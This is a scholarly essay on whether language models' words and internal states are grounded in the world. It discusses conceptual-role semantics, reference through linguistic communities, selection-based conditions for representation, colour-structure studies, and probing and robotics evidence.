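In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the assumption that reference determines meaning, which they attribute to the octopus argument. In the standard philosophical example, "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in meaning. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a concept's meaning comes from its conceptual role, the part it plays among other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises the argument for this view as follows. People understand "justice", "prime number" and "quark" without perceiving what these words stand for, so relations to other concepts must provide much of the meaning. Text can reveal those relations, so a model can learn that part of the meaning from text.

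There is decent evidence for the last step. For example, Xu and colleagues found that the models best at identifying concepts from descriptions also arrange those concepts most similarly to one another. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) suggests how this could happen. When people use words to refer to things, they leave traces in the relations between words, and training can turn those traces into stable numerical relations inside a model.

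Coelho Mollo and Millière object that countless networks of concepts could be equally consistent, so something outside the network has to determine which one fits our world. Floridi and colleagues add that human conceptual roles themselves depend on sensory experience and social practice. The examples also favour Piantadosi and Hill's view. "Quark" has little sensory content, whereas the role of "pain" includes more than its relations to other words. A jab causes pain, and pain makes someone pull their hand away. A text-only model can represent the connections between "jab", "pain" and "flinch", but it has no bodily sensations or movements to connect those representations to.

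A different defence starts from the fact that people can refer to things they know almost nothing about. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe a student, Luke, who texts a friend that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. The only sentence Luke has read about Peano was false, because Gödel proved the result. Luke's message is still about Peano, which is why it is false. If ants happened to trace the same sentence as they walked, it wouldn't be about anyone.

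Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that reference depends on the history of a word in a community, not on a speaker's experience or true beliefs. They also use Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet where a liquid that looks and behaves like water has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on Earth and Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs, but their word "water" referred to different liquids. Speakers can also rely on experts, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms when they say "elm".

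The words in a language model's training text have histories that connect them to things. On this argument, the model's own words refer too if it belongs to the community that uses those words, or is connected to that community in the right way. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models meet this condition. They say that a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use a word as others do, and that it is hard to tell whether a model has one. They also warn against expecting more of a model than of a child, who refers to things without any theory of reference.

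Their last example is Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen for contact. Once he can hold a conversation, most people would probably accept that his messages about Peano refer to Peano. By the same reasoning, he could refer to sunburn. He presumably wouldn't know what sunburn feels like, and the argument gives no reason to think he would.

Even if a model's words refer to things, this may also reveal little about its representations. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that even n-gram models, which choose the next word from counts of short word sequences, produce meaningful text. If so, a system can write a meaningful sentence about pressure with almost no representation of pressure. Mandelkern and Linzen similarly distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model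 itself refers to anything.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are concerned with the internal states themselves. The published version of their argument, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for a state to have referential grounding:

1. It stands in a suitable causal or informational relation to the thing it represents.
2. It has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

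Smoke carries information about fire, but it can't represent or misrepresent fire because it doesn't have the function of indicating it. Some neurons in the visual cortex both carry information about edges and have the function of indicating them, because evolution selected them for responding to edges. If one of these neurons responds when there is no edge, it misrepresents what is there.

For the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people's dealings with the world shape what they write. Most people know about enriched uranium only from others, but their thoughts are still about uranium. A language model learns from what people write, which adds one more step between it and the uranium. For the second condition, they rely mainly on the later stage of training, in which human raters compare a model's answers partly for truthfulness. This training favours internal states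 that help the model give true answers. They argue more cautiously that predicting text alone might be enough in limited domains. For example, a model trained on the moves of a board game can develop states that track the positions of the pieces.

The argument about raters has a gap, because raters reward answers they believe. If most of them share a misconception about pipes, training may favour states that match it. Rewards also apply to a whole answer rather than to individual states. To show that a particular "pressure" direction has the function of tracking pressure, researchers would need evidence that training kept or strengthened it because it helped the model say true things about pressure.

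The raters may also connect the model's states indirectly to bodily feelings. Someone who judges a description of cramp can compare it with her own memory of cramp, so her experience has a small influence on the model, although this doesn't give the model the feeling.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects that language can produce only concepts about grounding, and that the two conditions are just another description of it. This objection seems to apply to any description. A description of digestion can be true of a stomach even though it can't digest anything. The better question is whether language models meet the conditions.

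### Borrowed grounding

Floridi and colleagues agree that the connection between a model and the world runs through people, but they think this is exactly why it doesn't count. Their argument, from December 2025, is that models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. They compare two ways of answering a question:

human route: question → reliable texts → claims about the world

model route: question → prompt → trained model → output → a user's interpretation → claims about the world

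A person also has a direct connection to the world through experience, and the model's route has none. Floridi and colleagues count a model's answer as sound if every claim in it is one that a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable texts:

claims in the model's answer ⊆ claims supported by the human route

For example, the inputs to photosynthesis are light, carbon dioxide and water. The list "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound, while "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is unsound because reliable texts don't support the claim that soil is an input.

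The argument about grounding is that human writers have already connected their words to the world through perception, action and their responsibility to other speakers. The model learns patterns in what they wrote, and the user interprets its output as being about the world. The model's correct answers therefore depend on grounding that the writers and the user supply.

This is a fair account of how text-only models learn, and Coelho Mollo and Millière would accept most of it. They disagree with Floridi and colleagues about whether an indirect connection to the world counts as grounding. The diagram can't settle this, because Floridi and colleagues drew it without a link from the model to the world and assigned the interpretation to the user. Coelho Mollo and Millière would include an indirect link, as they would for a person who has only read about uranium. Floridi and colleagues can reply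 that this person has other experiences to build on. Their objection would then be that the model lacks experience in general, not that it learned any particular thing from text.

The same issue arises when Floridi and colleagues discuss machines with cameras or robot arms. They regard an image file or a sensor reading as one more representation, which gives a machine more content but no contact with the world. But a brain also works with signals from the eyes and skin. To explain why nerve signals provide contact and sensor signals don't, they appeal to people's conscious experience. Their argument then depends on whether machines can be conscious, which is a different question from whether machines' internal states carry information about the world. They acknowledge that it remains contentious whether richer sensorimotor coupling could one day be enough for contact with the world.

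### What a match in structure can establish

Colour is a useful test case because researchers have studied in detail how similar different colours look to people. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021) compared language models' representations of colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that the arrangement of colours in the models corresponded to the arrangement in CIELAB. They also describe a study by Patel and Pavlick in which GPT-3 was given a few colour names paired with numerical colour codes and then produced good codes for other names.

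A model that has never processed an image can learn from text that red is more like orange than like green. Abdou and colleagues consider a perfect match with human colour perception unlikely, because many things besides perception influence language. For example, people call hair "red" when its colour is closer to orange.

The result refutes the claim that relations between sensations cannot be learned from text. It is less clear what else the result shows, because matching relations may not determine which item is which. Suppose a simplified colour space puts red at (1, 0), green at (−1, 0), yellow at (0, 1) and blue at (0, −1). If red and green swap places, every distance stays the same. They are still 2 apart, and each is about 1.41 from yellow. Representational similarity analysis compares only these distances, so it would give the swapped arrangement a perfect score.

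In a real model, other relations would reveal this swap, since "red" goes with blood and "green" with grass. An old philosophical puzzle describes a swap that no such relations would reveal. In it, two populations are alike except that, from birth, members of the second have the sensation of green where members of the first have the sensation of red. Both populations learn the word "red" from blood and ripe tomatoes, call the same things red, find the same colours similar and associate red with the same emotions. The two sensations have the same relations to everything else but feel different.

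The two populations would write the same text, so two models trained on it separately, with the same design and the same random starting values, would end up with identical parameters. Every probe, feature and steering experiment would then give the same result for both. Researchers could not tell from the inside of either model which sensation the writers had when they wrote "red", let alone whether the model has a sensation itself.

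Some philosophers deny that the puzzle describes a real possibility, because they think a sensation is nothing more than its relations to causes, reactions and other sensations. This view is more convincing for pain than for colour, because it is hard to imagine a pleasant feeling that people dread, complain about and try to stop. Even if the view is right, those relations include causes such as a jab and reactions such as a flinch, so a match among words would cover only some of them. Matching structure is therefore good evidence that a model has learned how people's sensations relate to one another, but almost no evidence about what those sensations feel like.

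### What internal evidence can decide

*Agentic Large Language Models* describes Ellie Pavlick's view that researchers should ultimately settle the question of grounding empirically, by studying whether models' representations have the right structure. How far such studies can settle it depends on what "grounding" means.

A probe can't find sensorimotor grounding in a text-only model, because the model has no sensory or motor signals to connect words to. Features that correlate with human touch ratings, such as those in *The Grounding Gap*, represent what the model has learned about people's associations. If a model also receives signals from a body, researchers can test Barsalou's claim directly. They could find a direction for weight using a robot's joint signals as it lifts boxes, then check whether the direction is active when the model reads "a heavy box". Ablating the direction would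 test whether the model uses it to understand such phrases, and steering along it while the robot lifts something would test whether the model uses the same representation for lifting.

Internal evidence from probes, steering and ablation is more useful for assessing causal or informational grounding. It is relevant to the first of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions if the information concerns the world and not just the prompt. For instance, a language model that receives live data from a gauge has a current causal link to the pressure in a pipe without touching the pipe. Researchers could change the real pressure and test whether the same direction in the model's activations responds to both the readings and ordinary descriptions of pressure.

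Testing the second condition, selection, requires the training history as well as the activations. Models trained on identical text from Earth and Twin Earth would have identical activations, but on Mandelkern and Linzen's account their word "water" could refer to different liquids. Researchers could compare versions of a model from before and after the raters' feedback, and test whether the states that training strengthened are the ones the model needs to answer truthfully.

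In a post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's training is so unlike human development that its states may represent things that don't correspond to human concepts, even though people wrote the text. If so, the label "fear" for a direction would only be approximate. The dispute over "functional emotions", about whether a "desperate" vector represents an emotion or a kind of situation, is partly about how well such labels fit.

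Methods such as probing and steering mostly can't test for social grounding. A probe might show that a model represents what a listener knows or what a speaker intends, and steering might show that these representations affect its replies. Such results would be relevant to the lightweight intention that Mandelkern and Linzen discuss. But Floridi and colleagues also require a speaker to make commitments and take responsibility for them. Gubelmann argues that feedback from raters already involves models in practices with norms. Floridi and colleagues reply that people use models within such practices without the models taking part. Whether someone can hold a model responsible depends on how people treat it and perhaps on whether it is an agent, so finding a direction in its activations couldn't answer the question.

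### Images, touch and robot action

Images give a model information about the world that doesn't pass through words, although people usually choose and take the pictures. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, earlier research found that 12 language models trained only on text and 14 models trained only on images arranged their representations similarly enough for a linear mapping to connect them. Text therefore provided some of the same structure as images. This fits the finding that a text-only Qwen3 model gave better sensory ratings than one also trained on images.

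More direct evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Wu and others (not the team that trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings). According to Floridi and colleagues, the experiment separated information about a scene from ordinary linguistic context, in both text-only models and models that take images. The models gave the right word a higher probability when the scene matched it, and word associations alone could not explain the increase. Wu's team traced the effect to attention heads in the middle layers, which collected information about the scene and passed it to the position where the model predicts the word. Disabling some of these heads made the predictions worse.

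This is causal evidence of a link between a scene and a word, which a probe could not provide. Floridi and colleagues reply that the model has only connected two representations, since the scene reaches it as pixels or text. The experiment can't rule that out, but it shows how a visual signal affects the use of a word. The experiment is also limited as evidence about embodied concepts. Floridi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jones, Bergen and Trott in which models with image training differed from people on affordances, the actions that an object makes possible.

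Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither images nor a body is necessary for referential grounding, and that neither guarantees it. Attaching a finished language model to a robot to turn requests into commands doesn't by itself give the model's representations any new connection to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training can make a difference when it combines perception, action and success. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series learn from images, language, records of movement and signals about the robot's own joints. Training probably preserves some of these models' internal states because they help the robot act successfully, which is the kind of selection the second condition requires. This inference is based on how the models learn, and confirming it would require an experiment like the one with heavy boxes described above.

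Touch would add information about force that images can't provide. In the earlier crate example, a camera may record no difference between two weak pushes that cancel out and two strong ones, but force sensors in a robot's hands would. A robot that had to hold an egg without crushing it would need to use those signals, so its training would favour states that track pressure on its fingers. Those states could meet both conditions for being about pressure without relying on human descriptions. They wouldn't give the robot any counterpart of discomfort unless pressure also mattered to it in another way, such as through training that penalised damage to its hands. Even then, a probe could show that the robot represents the damage, and steering could show that the robot acts to avoid it, but neither would show that the robot feels pain.
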